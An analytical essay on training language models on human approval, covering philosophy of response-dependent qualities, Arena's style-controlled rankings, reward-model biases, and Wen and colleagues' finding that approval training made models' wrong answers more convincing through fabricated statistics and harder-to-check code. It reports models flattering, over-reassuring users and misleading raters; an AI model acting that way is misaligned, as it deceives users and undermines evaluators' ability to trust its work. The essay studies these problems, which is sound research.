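Training a system on approval can affect what a user believes and does, even if the system has no long-term plan and no memory of the user. Suppose it gives one person a single answer and the conversation ends there. That answer is still more likely to be the kind that earlier raters approved of, because training selected for such answers before this person asked anything.

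The policy may also learn to fit its answers to the individual, because the reward model scores each answer together with the question. Questions often reveal how much someone knows, what they hope to hear or what they have already decided. If raters liked reassurance in response to anxious questions, the policy can learn to reassure anxious people even when the facts are worrying. Much of this tailoring is useful, as when a beginner gets a simpler explanation. To judge a particular case, we can again ask whether the person would still approve after learning the facts.

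Users may be easier to mislead than the raters were. Raters often compare two answers, and a contradiction between them can prompt a check. A chatbot user usually gets one answer, with no second answer to contradict it. A wrong answer does little harm if the user can easily check it or doesn't intend to act on it. The risk is greater when users ask because they have no other way to find out, like the customers in Liang and colleagues' shop.

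## The view that the reader's reaction is sometimes the quality itself

With some requests, a reader can hardly approve of the answer without benefiting from it. Someone who asks a chatbot for a joke to cheer them up and laughs has got what they wanted. A consoling message has achieved much of its purpose if the reader feels consoled by the end. However, the customer who bought the wrong television approved of an answer that did her no good, and a mathematical proof can convince every reader and still contain a mistake.

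On the mixed view, the reader's reaction is the quality itself for some requests and only a sign of it for others. Someone who asks for a joke wants to be amused, so a developer who rewards approval of jokes rewards what users asked for. But someone who asks for a proof wants a valid one, and a developer who rewards approval of proofs rewards those that convince readers, which are often but not always valid.

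### Qualities that depend on a response

David Hume drew this distinction in the eighteenth century, in *Of the Standard of Taste*, between sentiments, such as pleasure in a poem, and judgments about matters of fact. He describes a view on which "all sentiment is right", because a feeling refers to nothing beyond itself. On this view, at most one of a thousand different opinions on a factual question can be true, but a thousand different feelings about a poem can all be right.

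Hume thinks this view goes too far, since nobody takes seriously a reader who ranks the minor poet John Ogilby with Milton. He compares beauty to color. We call the color an object appears to have in daylight, to a healthy eye, its true color, even if color exists only in the mind. Beauty similarly depends on how people respond in good conditions. Good conditions for judging a work of any importance include more than one reading, because a "flutter or hurry of thought" confuses the first. Raters who approve of an AI answer as they read it have normally read it only once.

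Philosophers now call such qualities response-dependent, a term that Mark Johnston introduced in 1989. Pettit (2005) explains in *Response-Dependence Theories* that something is red if and only if it would look red under normal conditions. A response-independent concept applies to a thing because of the thing's nature, whatever impression it makes on people.

The philosopher Crispin Wright developed one of the best-known modern accounts of this view from a question in Plato's *Euthyphro*. Socrates and Euthyphro agree that the gods love all pious acts and no others, but they disagree about whether the acts are pious because the gods love them or the gods love them because they are pious. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Primary and Secondary Qualities* describes how Wright applies this question to color and shape. He argues that the judgments of normal observers in good light determine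 which things are red, but that observers' judgments of shape only track a fact, because measuring an object's sides and angles overrides how it looks.

Wright also requires that we describe the good conditions without assuming the fact in question. This suggests a test for AI answers. Suppose we try to define a good answer as one that an attentive reader would approve of. For a joke, we might have to add that the reader knows the people it is about. For the claim that a television has 8K resolution, we would have to add that the reader already knows whether it does. That assumes the very fact that the reader's approval was supposed to establish, so the claim's truth doesn't depend on the response. (Wright's own account covers judgments and leaves out feelings such as amusement, but Johnston's definition allows for other responses.)

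Even being funny may take more than making someone laugh. In *Rational Sentimentalism*, Justin D'Arms and Daniel Jacobson hold that a funny joke is one that merits amusement, so a good joke would still be funny if a tired reader didn't laugh. Olson (2023), in a review with the same title as the book, objects that it remains unclear how we could find out what merits a response. A user who only wants cheering up doesn't need to know, but a rater who has to say which of two jokes is funnier is estimating how a suitable audience would react, and the estimate can be wrong.

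Whether a message is consoling also depends on the reader's reaction. A paid annotator who reads a message meant for a grieving stranger can only guess whether it would console that person, so the annotator's approval is indirect evidence. A thumbs up from the grieving person is much more direct evidence that the message consoled them.

### Style as part of what the user gets

Lambert argues that style is a lasting source of value to people, in reply to critics who have dismissed RLHF as "just style transfer", meaning that it changes only an answer's manner. He points out that retelling known stories can produce a bestseller such as *Sapiens*, Yuval Noah Harari's history of humankind. If RLHF makes a model more fun to use, he counts that as "delivered value" whatever the model's benchmark scores. For example, he attributes the success of Meta's Llama 3 on Arena to answers that were livelier,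 shorter and more clever than those of its contemporaries.

He also argues that style and information are hard to separate. He prints two answers explaining what RLHF is, from versions of the same model before and after training on preferences. The later answer contains similar information but is longer and adds headings and numbered lists. A reader looking for one application of RLHF would find it faster in the later answer, while one who wanted the basic idea in two sentences would have more to read. Both would be reacting to a real difference in how useful the answer was to them.

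Lambert doesn't think every gain in approval is valuable. He writes that developers often took this kind of training too far, and that it can severely damage a model's mathematics or coding. He also notes that longer answers can feel more thorough or trustworthy to people who judge quickly. His argument needs a limit here, because the same extra paragraph may make a reader both enjoy an answer more and trust it more. The enjoyment is a benefit in itself, but the trust benefits the reader only if the answer deserves it.

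### The feeling of clarity

Clarity is harder to classify, because an explanation is clear to somebody, yet readers can be wrong about whether they have understood it. In *The seductions of clarity*, the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen proposes that, since we can't investigate everything to the end, we often use our feelings to judge when we have thought enough. We keep inquiring when we are confused and feel able to stop when things seem clear. A false sense of understanding is therefore dangerous because it can lead us to stop too early.

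Understanding a subject involves seeing how its facts connect and being able to explain or predict new cases. It usually comes with a pleasant feeling that things are falling into place, but a person can have this feeling without the understanding. Someone who wants to produce only the feeling has an advantage over an honest teacher, because they can simplify and connect things without worrying about accuracy. Nguyen calls the result a "cartoon of understanding". The feeling also leads people to stop looking before they find the flaws.

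His main examples are conspiracy theories and the numerical scores that institutions use to measure performance. He presents his account as a plausible hypothesis that needs more empirical work. There is some evidence for a simpler version, in which people are more likely to believe a statement when it is familiar or printed in a legible font. Relying on these cues works well where most of the statements people encounter are true.

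Nobody has to intend the deception. Nguyen borrows the philosopher A. W. Eaton's idea that a feature of an artifact can arise by accident and still acquire a function if people keep reproducing it for its effect. RLHF fits this description well. If raters approve of numbered explanations because they make the raters feel that they understand, producing that feeling becomes part of the explanations' function.

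A reader's reaction is more informative when it is bad. If readers who know the basics find an explanation confusing, it was not clear to them, but readers who find it clear may only feel that they have understood it. *Irresponsible Counselors*, a 2026 paper on AI as a source of personal advice, cites two kinds of evidence that people can feel they understand something when they don't. People think they know how zippers and bicycles work until someone asks them to explain the mechanism in detail. And in a study by Chromik and colleagues, people who had read an AI system's explanations felt they understood the system but did poorly at predicting its decisions. Asking readers to explain or predict something would be a better test of clarity than asking them whether the answer was clear.

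### When feeling helped is help

Reassurance can be valuable for the feeling it gives. In *Empathy on Demand* (2026), people read replies about verbal harassment from language models and from human experts. They felt more heard after the models' replies (an average rating of 5.43, compared with 4.15 for the experts') and more able to cope (5.45, compared with 3.83). Their ratings are nearly conclusive evidence of whether they felt heard, but how able they felt to cope is partly a prediction about the next time someone insults them, although confidence may help make it come true.

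A reader's feeling of being helped matters less when the question is factual. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) gave high school graduates difficult problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam, together with an AI's answers. Half of the answers were wrong, and participants earned a bonus for each answer they judged correctly. Participants who saw only the answers accepted 61% of the right ones and about 53% of the wrong ones. A group that also saw an argument for each answer accepted 75% of the right answers and about 58% of the wrong ones. A group that saw arguments for and against each answer accepted 68% of the right answers and about 47% of the wrong ones.

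Palod and colleagues conclude that one-sided explanations are persuasive without being informative, which seems slightly too strong because acceptance rose more for right answers than for wrong ones. With only 25 people in each group, the experiment can't measure such differences precisely. But one-sided explanations did make people more willing to accept wrong answers, which doesn't help readers who want the right answer.

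Participants' sense of what was helpful was also a poor guide to what helped them judge answers accurately. Another group saw the full text that the AI had generated while working on each problem. They judged answers with 60% accuracy, the same as the group that saw arguments on both sides. Yet participants rated these texts, and summaries of them, as the least helpful for understanding how the AI had reached its answer.

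Feeling helped is itself a form of help when the person wanted that feeling and it doesn't rest on a false belief. The feeling can also be a means to something else, as when reassurance gives someone the courage to call a doctor, but then we have to check whether they call. If the person wanted a correct answer, feeling helped is at most evidence that they got one.

### The merits of one answer

Most answers serve several aims at once. Suppose someone has forgotten their blood pressure tablets for two days. They fear they have damaged their heart, and they ask a chatbot whether to take a double dose. The chatbot replies that many people forget their tablets and there is no reason to feel ashamed. It adds that two missed days are unlikely to have done lasting harm, and that the person should take the next tablet at the usual time without doubling it. The reader feels calmer and gives the answer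 a thumbs up.

| Possible merit | Does the reader's reaction settle it? | What else would settle it? |
|---|---|---|
| The reply felt kind | Yes | Nothing more is needed |
| The reader is calmer | Yes, for the moment | Nothing more is needed |
| The calm is justified | No | The medical risk of missing two days |
| The instructions are clear | Partly, since confusion would show that they aren't | Asking the reader what they will do tomorrow |
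| The advice on the dose is right | No | Medical guidance for that drug |
| Nothing important is missing | No | A review by a doctor or pharmacist |

The advice in the last row is standard for many blood pressure drugs, but a few, such as clonidine, can cause a dangerous rise in blood pressure when a patient suddenly stops taking them. The chatbot never asked which drug it was, and a reader who doesn't know about this risk can't react to the missing question.

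The merits also affect one another. A reader calmed by a kind reply is less likely to phone a pharmacist, who would have asked for the drug's name. The kindness is still a merit, because a brusque reply with the same omission would have been worse for someone whose drug carried no such risk. But the brusque reply might have been safer for a reader taking clonidine, who would have been worried enough to call.

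### Objections from both sides

Even if this sorting is right, a thumbs up doesn't show which merits earned it. Suppose that, in the Bradley-Terry model, the difference between two answers' scores is their difference in warmth plus their difference in apparent accuracy. If one answer is 1 point warmer and seems equally accurate, about 73% of readers will choose it. If it is instead 1 point colder but seems 2 points more accurate, about 73% will still choose it. It takes many such pairs to separate the effect of warmth from that of apparent accuracy.

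*JudgeProfile* (2026), a study of AI judges, distinguishes disagreements in which only one judge noticed an error from those in which both noticed it but one cared less. The distinction applies equally to people. The remedies differ because a judge who missed the error needs better information, while one who noticed it and cared less has different priorities. A single vote doesn't show which kind of disagreement occurred.

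*The Human Creativity Benchmark* (Hopkins, Nulty and colleagues, 2026) separated the two kinds of merit by asking professional designers and video editors to rate AI work on several scales. They agreed more about whether the work followed the instructions than about its visual appeal. In the final stage of making advertising images, two models scored almost the same for following instructions (4.00 and 4.03) but differed in visual appeal (3.90 and 2.97). Hopkins and colleagues argue that a single quality score would hide where a model has to be correct and where it should adapt to the user's taste, though they acknowledge that their scales don't divide neatly into objective and subjective.

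A defender of the measurement view could accept all this and treat a given audience's response as one more thing to measure. That works when the audience has similar tastes. But Hume observes that a reader may love Ovid at twenty, Horace at forty and Tacitus at fifty, and he thinks no standard can decide between such preferences. An average rating would depend on how many readers of each age were asked, and might suit none of them.

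Supporters of the effect view can object that the mixed view trusts pleasant reactions too much. In *LLMs Generate Kitsch* (2026), readers compared stories by people and by language models, and rated the model's story more enjoyable 67% of the time. In one comparison, the chance of preferring the model's story rose from 52% to 80% when readers also judged it kitschier. Some of these readers might be happy to enjoy kitsch, while others might wish they had spent the time on something better. Hume describes a florid kind of beauty that "pleases at first" and soon becomes tiresome.

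*Constructive Alignment* (2026) uses the term "reflective endorsement" for the degree to which a person, looking back, still supports how things went. Approval at the time of reading may be a poor guide to it. *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026) draws on psychological research to argue that immediate judgments rely on cues such as fluency, whereas reflective ones can take account of outcomes and longer-term goals. A lonely person might give every flattering reply a thumbs up and still wish, on reflection, that the chatbot had encouraged them to see friends. They could feel this way before anything had gone wrong.

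Defenders of the mixed view can answer this objection by counting only reactions that the reader would endorse on reflection. But then a laugh or a feeling of comfort is no longer enough to show that the answer is good, and approval becomes strong evidence of quality rather than the quality itself, even in cases where the two had seemed the same. Reflection can also mislead. Someone who enjoyed a sentimental story may later disown the pleasure because their friends look down on such stories, and it isn't obvious that the later verdict is better.

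## Whether length, formatting and tone win votes without better content

In August 2024, OpenAI's small and cheap GPT-4o mini shared sixth place on Arena with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, although anecdotes from users suggested that Claude was better. Li and colleagues, who worked on the site, suspected that visitors were voting partly on style. When they adjusted the scores for length and formatting, GPT-4o mini fell to eleventh and Claude rose to fourth.

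Longer and more heavily formatted answers tend to win more votes. They may win because they impress readers, because they also tend to have better content, or because length and layout make the content more useful. Only in the first case would presentation win votes without improving the answer.

### How Arena separates style from the model

Arena ranks models with a regression. For each vote, it records which models wrote the two answers and which answer won. It then finds the model scores that make the recorded results most likely under the Bradley-Terry formula. Anything that helps a model's answers win, including their length, raises its score.

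Style control adds further terms to the formula:

P(left answer wins) = 1 / (1 + e^−(left model's score − right model's score + style terms))

Each style term is a coefficient multiplied by the difference between the two answers in one style feature. Li and colleagues used four features: length in tokens (words or pieces of words), and the numbers of headings, lists and bold passages. The regression estimates the coefficients together with the model scores. If long answers tend to win whichever model writes them, length gets a positive coefficient, and models that write long answers get lower scores than they would without the length term.

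For length, the difference is

(length of A − length of B) / (length of A + length of B)

The formula divides the difference in length between two answers by their combined length. Answers of 500 and 520 tokens get 20/1,020, or about 0.02, while answers of 20 and 40 tokens get 20/60, or about 0.33. The same 20-token difference reasonably counts for less in the longer pair, since a reader would hardly notice it there. Doubling the length always counts the same, whether an answer grows from 20 tokens to 40 or from 1,000 to 2,000.

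One version of AlpacaEval, a benchmark in which an AI judge compares answers, instead divides the difference in tokens by its standard deviation and then flattens extreme values. With that formula, 20 extra tokens count the same in a short answer as in a long one. Li and colleagues acknowledge that what counts as style is partly a matter of interpretation. They mention that the regression could also include words associated with refusals, although whether a chatbot refuses a request seems to be a matter of content.

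The original version of their post, LMSYS's *Does style matter?*, gives the estimated coefficients. (LMSYS is the research group that started Arena.) The researchers rescaled the features so that the coefficients could be compared:

| Features in the regression | Length | Lists | Headings | Bold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length and formatting | 0.249 | 0.031 | 0.024 | 0.019 |
| Formatting only | – | 0.111 | 0.044 | 0.056 |
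| Length only | 0.267 | – | – | – |

Length affects votes about eight times as much as lists, the next largest feature. Assuming the effects are measured per standard deviation, as is usual, an answer one standard deviation longer than its rival wins about 56% of the time when the models are equally strong and the formatting is the same. The same difference in lists raises the chance only to about 51%. These advantages are modest in a single vote but large enough to reorder models whose scores are close.

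The coefficient for lists falls from 0.111 to 0.031 when the regression includes length. Long answers tend to contain more lists, so the larger coefficient partly reflected the effect of length. If long answers also tend to be more accurate or complete, the coefficient for length may in turn partly reflect those qualities, which nobody measured.

Some models moved a long way in the overall ranking:

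| Model | Ordinary rank | Adjusted for length | Adjusted for formatting | Adjusted for both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o (latest) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2 mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

The leading model kept its place, so style did not fully explain success on Arena. On difficult prompts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from second to joint first and Claude 3 Opus from fourteenth to seventh, while GPT-4o mini fell from fourth to eleventh.

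### Tone and emojis

An adjusted score still includes the effect of any style feature left out of the adjustment. In April 2025, LMArena began adjusting for two more features, the number of emojis and the tone of the answer. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* describes how a Google model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, sorted the chatbots' tone into five categories from very negative to very positive. LMArena told the model to ignore the subject of the conversation and judge only how the chatbot expressed itself. "Very positive" meant enthusiastic and highly encouraging, and "neutral" meant calm and factual.

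Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78% of the time. Positive answers beat neutral ones 59% of the time. Very negative answers also beat neutral ones, 54% of the time. Arena suggests this is because some users ask a chatbot to insult them for fun and vote for the one that complies fully.

These are raw win rates, so part of the difference may come from stronger models sounding more cheerful. Positive tones also did better in the regression, which accounts for each model's strength, but the coefficients were small, ranging from −0.043 for negative to 0.029 for very positive, compared with 0.238 for length. Emojis may often appear in winning answers, but their coefficient was almost zero (−0.004) once the regression had accounted for tone and the other features.

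After these adjustments, Claude 3.7 rose while xAI's Grok-3 and an experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick fell. Meta had tuned this version for approval. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) quotes LMArena's complaint that Meta should have made it clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". We would expect the model to fall if the tuning had won votes partly through tone, but the fall doesn't prove this, since the tuning may have improved other things too.

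LMArena's examples show how hard it is to separate tone from content. In its example of a negative tone, a chatbot answers a riddle about Sally, who has three brothers, each with two sisters. The chatbot tells the user there was no need to mention that Sally is a girl, then concludes that she has seven sisters, when she has one. Someone who votes against this answer may dislike the rudeness or have noticed the mistake. If dismissive answers are wrong more often, the regression will attribute some of the votes against wrong answers to tone.

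### A second leaderboard

Preferences for length and formatting also appear outside Arena. *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes a leaderboard run by Scale AI, a company that sells data for training AI. The voters are registered users of a chat application that occasionally shows them a second answer from another model and asks which they prefer. An answer won 67% of the time when it was 2,000 tokens longer than its rival and 20% of the time when it was 2,000 tokens shorter. If the remaining 13% were ties, the longer answer won about 77% of the votes that picked a winner.

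Most of the voters (89%) had been to college, and most of the questions needed only high school or undergraduate knowledge. Many voters could presumably have judged the content if they had taken the time.

Scale AI's regression adjusts for differences in token count, formatting and loading time. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro came first in the ordinary ranking and fourth after all three adjustments. Adjusting for formatting raised OpenAI's o3 from ninth to fifth. Scale AI had noticed that o3 often returned plain text because of how its programming interface worked. That has little to do with the quality of the content, so o3's low ordinary rank suggests that voters care about layout. But they may care because plain text is harder to read, which is a real disadvantage.

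Users also tended to prefer answers that took longer to load. Scale AI suspects that users unconsciously take the wait as a sign of careful thought. Lambert similarly observes that users may think less of a model that replies too fast.

The adjustment for loading time may go too far, however. Scale AI tested Claude Opus 4.1 with and without extended thinking, in which the model works on a problem for longer before answering. The two versions tied for second place in the ordinary ranking. After the adjustment, the version without thinking fell to fourth and the version with thinking to seventh. Yet Scale AI found that extended thinking helped Claude models on difficult prompts, so the adjustment could have removed some of the benefit of thinking for longer.

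### How Arena handles style now

Arena publishes four of its leaderboards (text, uploaded images, web search and documents) both with and without style control. In October 2026, the tracking site LLM Reference listed the style-controlled version as the default view of the text ranking. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, Arena noticed in August 2025 that style had different effects on answers from models that search the web, and it made the ranking without style control the default for web search while it studied those effects. So a style correction estimated from one kind of question may be wrong for another.

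The effects seem to have changed little over time. LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data*, which covers votes up to July 2025, reports fairly stable style coefficients. We would expect the length coefficient to fall if visitors had been learning not to reward padding.

In 2024, LMSYS said it was looking forward to running randomized trials of length and formatting. It isn't clear that any took place. In April 2025, LMArena still described its analysis of tone as observational. According to Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, the changelog has included every update to the ranking method since July 2025. The changelog's entries up to October 26, 2026 mention no such trial, but a trial that didn't change the ranking wouldn't need to be listed.

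Arena has something close to a randomized test of another feature, the side of the screen on which an answer appears. Since March 2026, it has turned 10% of its ordinary chats with a single model into comparisons between two randomly chosen models. Arena found that votes in these comparisons favored the answer on the left. If the models are also assigned to sides at random, the answers on the left are no better on average, so their advantage must come from how people read or vote rather than from their content. Arena doesn't report the size of the advantage.

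In the same comparisons, models did better when a model from the same company had written the earlier part of the conversation. The cause is uncertain. Users may have become used to one company's style, or a model may be better at continuing text from a related model. LMArena had earlier found that Gemini models' performance dropped less in later rounds of a conversation when the previous winning answer also came from a Gemini model. Arena corrects for both advantages by adding terms to the regression, which it can do without knowing why they occur.

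### Three explanations for the same coefficient

At least three causal patterns would produce a positive coefficient for length. In the table, the arrows mean "causes", and the last two columns give the result to expect under each pattern if a researcher changes an answer but keeps its facts the same.

| Pattern | Causes | Padding added | Same facts explained more fully |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length impresses readers | length → approval | Approval rises | Approval rises, but readers understand no more |
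| Length accompanies better content | content → length, content → approval | No change | No change |
| Length makes the answer better | length → usefulness → approval | No change, or approval falls | Approval rises, and readers understand more |

Suppose someone asks why their bread didn't rise. A chatbot that adds two paragraphs on the history of baking may look more knowledgeable just because its answer is longer. A chatbot that can identify five possible causes will write more than one that can identify two, and readers may vote for the extra causes rather than the length. Two chatbots may also name the same cause, but one adds how to test whether the yeast is alive, which makes its longer answer more useful.

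A length coefficient can combine three effects. In an invented example, a coefficient of 0.25 might consist of 0.10 for looking thorough, 0.10 for better content that tends to come with length, and 0.05 for fuller explanation. The regression estimates only the total. Subtracting the full 0.25 would therefore also remove the 0.15 that the answer deserved for its content and explanation. With no correction, the answer would keep the undeserved 0.10 for looking thorough.

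Giving each model its own score solves part of the problem, because a model that is better on average gets a higher score however long its answers are. But each model's answers also vary in quality, and if its better answers tend to be longer, the regression will still attribute some of their success to length.

More votes would make the estimate of the total more precise but would not help divide it. LMArena has made it easier to test other features by releasing its ranking code, including the part that handles style, and 140,000 conversations with counts of tokens and formatting. Someone could add a measure of factual accuracy to the regression and see how far the coefficient for length falls. That would show how much of the apparent effect of length came from accuracy, but some other unmeasured merit could still explain the rest.

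The patterns fit the three views of approval fairly closely. If length only accompanies better content, voters are responding to quality, as in the measurement view, and style control makes the ranking worse. If length impresses readers, the effect view is right about at least this part of their approval. In the mixed view, length can make an answer better, and readers may also enjoy a fuller or friendlier answer for its own sake.

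### Changing the presentation and keeping the content

Experiments can isolate the effect of presentation by changing nothing else. In *Causal Effects of Brevity on Style and Success* (2019), crowdworkers shortened social media posts to set lengths, and other crowdworkers rated the originals and the shortened versions. On average, shortened versions did better than the originals with cuts of up to 30% to 40%, and cuts of 10% to 20% did best. The result held across different groups of raters.

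If people liked length in itself, the longer original posts would have won. But posts are so short that readers can see at a glance whether any words are wasted, and people don't usually read them to learn something they can't check. When people ask a chatbot about something unfamiliar, they may take the length of the answer as a sign of how much work or knowledge went into it.

In the UC Irvine experiment on assured wording, Steyvers and colleagues also varied the length of the explanations that came with the model's answers (*What large language models know and what people think they know*, 2025). Longer explanations made people more confident that an answer was right, even when the answers were no more accurate. This is evidence that length impresses readers, but the researchers measured confidence, and people may be more confident in one answer and still prefer another.

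Other researchers put errors into the content to see whether raters penalized them. In *Style Over Substance* (2023), Wu and Aji collected machine-written answers with deliberate flaws. Some contained factual errors, some were too short, and others had the grammatical mistakes of an English learner. Raters judged the answers with factual errors more favorably than those that were too short or ungrammatical.

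Raters may have missed the false claims, or noticed them and cared more about language and detail. As a remedy, Wu and Aji asked for separate judgments of accuracy, helpfulness and language, and ranked the answers on each. If raters had noticed the errors but given them little weight, a separate question about accuracy should have revealed that. Separate ratings improved the judgments made by AI models, especially on accuracy, but made no significant difference for crowdworkers. This suggests that the crowdworkers had mostly missed the errors, perhaps because they couldn't recognize false claims or didn't check.

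Hosking and colleagues' finding about assertive answers points to the same weakness. A model told to sound assertive may also make different claims, so the answers were not identical in content. But the researchers' own count of the errors makes it unlikely that different claims alone explain the finding.

The evidence on formatting is harder to interpret. *From Lists to Emojis* (Zhang et al., 2024) reports that human raters, GPT-4 as a judge and leading reward models all favor answers with lists, links, bold text or emojis. In Arena's regressions, formatting plays only a small role once length is included, and emojis play none. Both findings can be true, because answers with emojis also tend to be cheerful and answers with lists tend to be long. Lists can also help readers find information, so a preference for them that remained after proper controls would not necessarily be a mistake. To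 find out, researchers would have to test whether readers of the formatted version find facts faster or remember more of them.

The experiments support a limited version of the effect view. An assured tone and a long explanation can make people trust an answer more than it deserves, and factual errors lower an answer's ratings less than clumsy writing does. However, none of these experiments measures how much of the length coefficient on Arena comes from readers being impressed. Padding Arena's answers and collecting votes on both versions would measure this directly.

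### Biases of readers and biases of reward models

A model may write long, heavily formatted answers even if readers don't especially want them, because it learns from the reward model's scores. Scale AI, reviewing earlier research, notes that reward models and AI judges consistently favor long and formatted answers whatever their quality. Some of that preference comes from the raters, but some may arise during training.

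In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) compared the choices of reward models and AI judges with those of people. They made pairs of answers in which one version had more of one of five features: length, structure (such as lists), jargon, flattery or vagueness. The models preferred that version in over 60% of cases, and their choices conflicted with people's in about 40%.

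They also looked at which answers in a set of training comparisons had these features. On average, the features correlated slightly negatively with people's choices (−0.12) and positively with the choices of a strong reward model (+0.36). Because −0.12 is an average over five features, people could still have favored length while disliking vagueness. The raters also weren't Arena's visitors. Still, it would be wrong to assume that readers share every preference of a reward model.

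A reward model can acquire such a preference because it has to predict votes from whatever it can detect in the text. Suppose raters choose the more accurate of two answers, and in the training data that answer is usually the longer one. A reward model that can't judge accuracy can still predict most of the votes from length. It will then give a high score to a long, wrong answer that these raters would have rejected. Zhang and colleagues found that a reward model learned a strong preference for a particular format even when less than 1% of the training comparisons favored it.

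The two kinds of bias need different remedies. To tell them apart, a developer could add padding to copies of correct answers and show each original and its padded copy to new raters and to the reward model. If only the reward model prefers the padded copies, the developer can train it on those pairs, labeled with the raters' choices. Bharadwaj and colleagues used a similar method, adding altered answers to the training data, and reduced disagreement with people's choices from about 39% to 33%. If the raters also prefer the padded copies, training the reward model on more of their votes would only reinforce that preference.

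## Whether training on approval makes wrong answers more convincing

People can trust an answer too much because it sounds confident or includes a long explanation, so a model trained on approval may learn to write wrong answers that more people accept. Wen and colleagues tested this in a study published in 2025 at ICLR, a machine-learning conference. They showed people answers from the same models before and after training and asked whether each answer was correct. People accepted more of the wrong answers that the models wrote after training. In 2026, ICLR published a re-examination that found serious faults in how Wen and colleagues had trained the models.

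### Two tasks and three rewards

The reading task used questions from QuALITY, a collection of passages that average about 5,000 tokens. Three to five people with no time limit had established the correct answer to each question. Wen and colleagues kept two options, the correct one and the wrong one with the most votes. The model had to choose between them and argue for its choice. In the programming task, it had to solve an algorithmic problem in Python.

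The researchers used a different small model from 2023 for each task, Llama 2 for reading and DeepSeek-Coder for programming, each with 7 billion parameters. They first trained both to imitate examples, with only 531 examples for the reading model. They then used the resulting models as the starting point for reinforcement learning.

The researchers trained the reading model separately with two reward models. One had learned from judgments people made, without a time limit, of whether an argument supported the right answer. The other had learned from 38,716 votes on Arena, so it predicted general approval. The programming model was rewarded, as described earlier, for passing the two simplest tests, so no ratings went into its reward.

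Thirty-five people, most of them teachers, writers, editors or students, judged the reading answers. They could see the passage throughout their three minutes. The ten students who judged the programs could run the code. The researchers had started with 45 readers and 20 programmers and dropped those who did badly in a trial, including some who agreed blindly with the model, so the remaining raters were probably harder to fool than most people.

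Raters used a five-step scale from 0% to 100% to give their confidence that an answer was correct, and any rating above 50% counted as approval. They didn't know which version of the model had written the answer, and no rater judged the same question twice.

### More approval for wrong answers

Training raised approval by 6.0 to 14.3 percentage points, while correctness barely changed. Raters made more mistakes, and the share of wrong answers they accepted as correct (the false positive rate) rose sharply.

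| Task and reward | Change in approval | Raters' error rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgments of correctness | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, Arena votes | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

In the first row, raters ended up doing worse than a coin toss.

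For the Arena reward, Wen and colleagues give enough figures to work out where the extra approval went. Correctness fell by 1.8 points. If we add the share of answers that raters approved to the share they misjudged, we count each approved wrong answer twice and each correct answer once. The change in approved wrong answers is therefore

(9.4 + 7.4 + 1.8) / 2 = 9.3 points

Almost all of the additional 9.4 points of approval went to wrong answers.

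The false positive rates come only from questions the model got wrong both before and after training, so harder questions can't explain the rise. Each comparison had about 100 such questions. If one person judged each answer, the standard error of the difference is about 7 points, so a rise of 18 or 24 points is unlikely to be due to chance.

Raters' confidence also changed. On the reading task, more of them were 100% sure that a wrong answer was right. On the programming task, the increase was mostly in raters who were 75% sure, perhaps because programmers know that a difficult program may hide a bug.

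### How the wrong answers changed

On the reading task, the starting model's wrong answers were often easy to spot. Some cited evidence that made no sense, and one defended option A at the start and option B at the end. After training, the model argued more consistently, picked quotations that suited its answer, and made up evidence that was more believable.

One question was about what would follow from redirecting funds to open-access journals. Both versions of the model wrongly answered that publishers would have more money. The starting model gave loose reasoning, while the trained model presented what looked like quotations from the passage, with precise figures such as a gain of $1.7 billion a year for the British economy. Wen and colleagues describe these statistics as fabricated. The rater accepted the trained model's answer, explaining that the "statistics in the article" supported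 it. The article was on the screen, but the rater had three minutes, and a passage of average length takes about 15 minutes to read at an ordinary speed.

Training made the model's wrong programs more likely to pass the tests raters wrote to check them. Before training, wrong programs typically failed a rater's first test. Afterwards, some passed all three to five of a rater's tests, although the model had never seen those tests.

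The trained model's programs were also harder to follow. In one case, the starting model's program passed 58.3% of the official tests and the trained model's passed only 26.8%. But the starting model had put the key step in a small separate function, where raters easily found the mistake. The trained model had written nested loops without a separate function, so raters relied on their own tests, which the program passed. Overall, the trained model's wrong programs had fewer separate functions and more complicated branching, and were less likely to contain the mistakes raters looked for first, such as reading past the end of a list.

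### Were the raters careless?

Raters worked at least as hard on the trained models' answers as on the starting models'. Readers used their full three minutes in both cases. Programmers spent an average of 558 seconds on the trained model's programs and 540 on the starting model's. They also wrote slightly more tests for the trained model's programs, and those tests were more varied.

Error rates rose for 71% of readers with the first reward, 76% of readers with the Arena reward and 90% of programmers, so the result didn't come from a few gullible people. The programming result is the least certain because there were only ten programmers. If training had made no difference, chance would produce a change at least this large about 5% of the time (p = 0.049, compared with 0.003 for each reading result).

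Wen and colleagues also trained comparison models on true correctness and had raters judge the models' answers to 160 of the questions. Correctness improved, and the false positive rate rose much less than it had with the other rewards. On the reading task, training didn't reward the model for explaining itself well, and its unconvincing arguments often left raters unsure. On the programming task, raters became more confident, and their confidence better matched whether the answers were correct. How much reinforcement learning makes wrong answers more convincing therefore depends on the reward.

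Training a model only for correctness, with no reward for human approval, can also make its mistakes harder to find. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained an OpenAI model to get the right answers to school mathematics problems. Its solutions grew longer and eventually became almost unreadable. Contractors who had 45 seconds to judge each solution became slower and less accurate. An answer that is hard to check isn't necessarily convincing, though, because a baffled rater may reject it.

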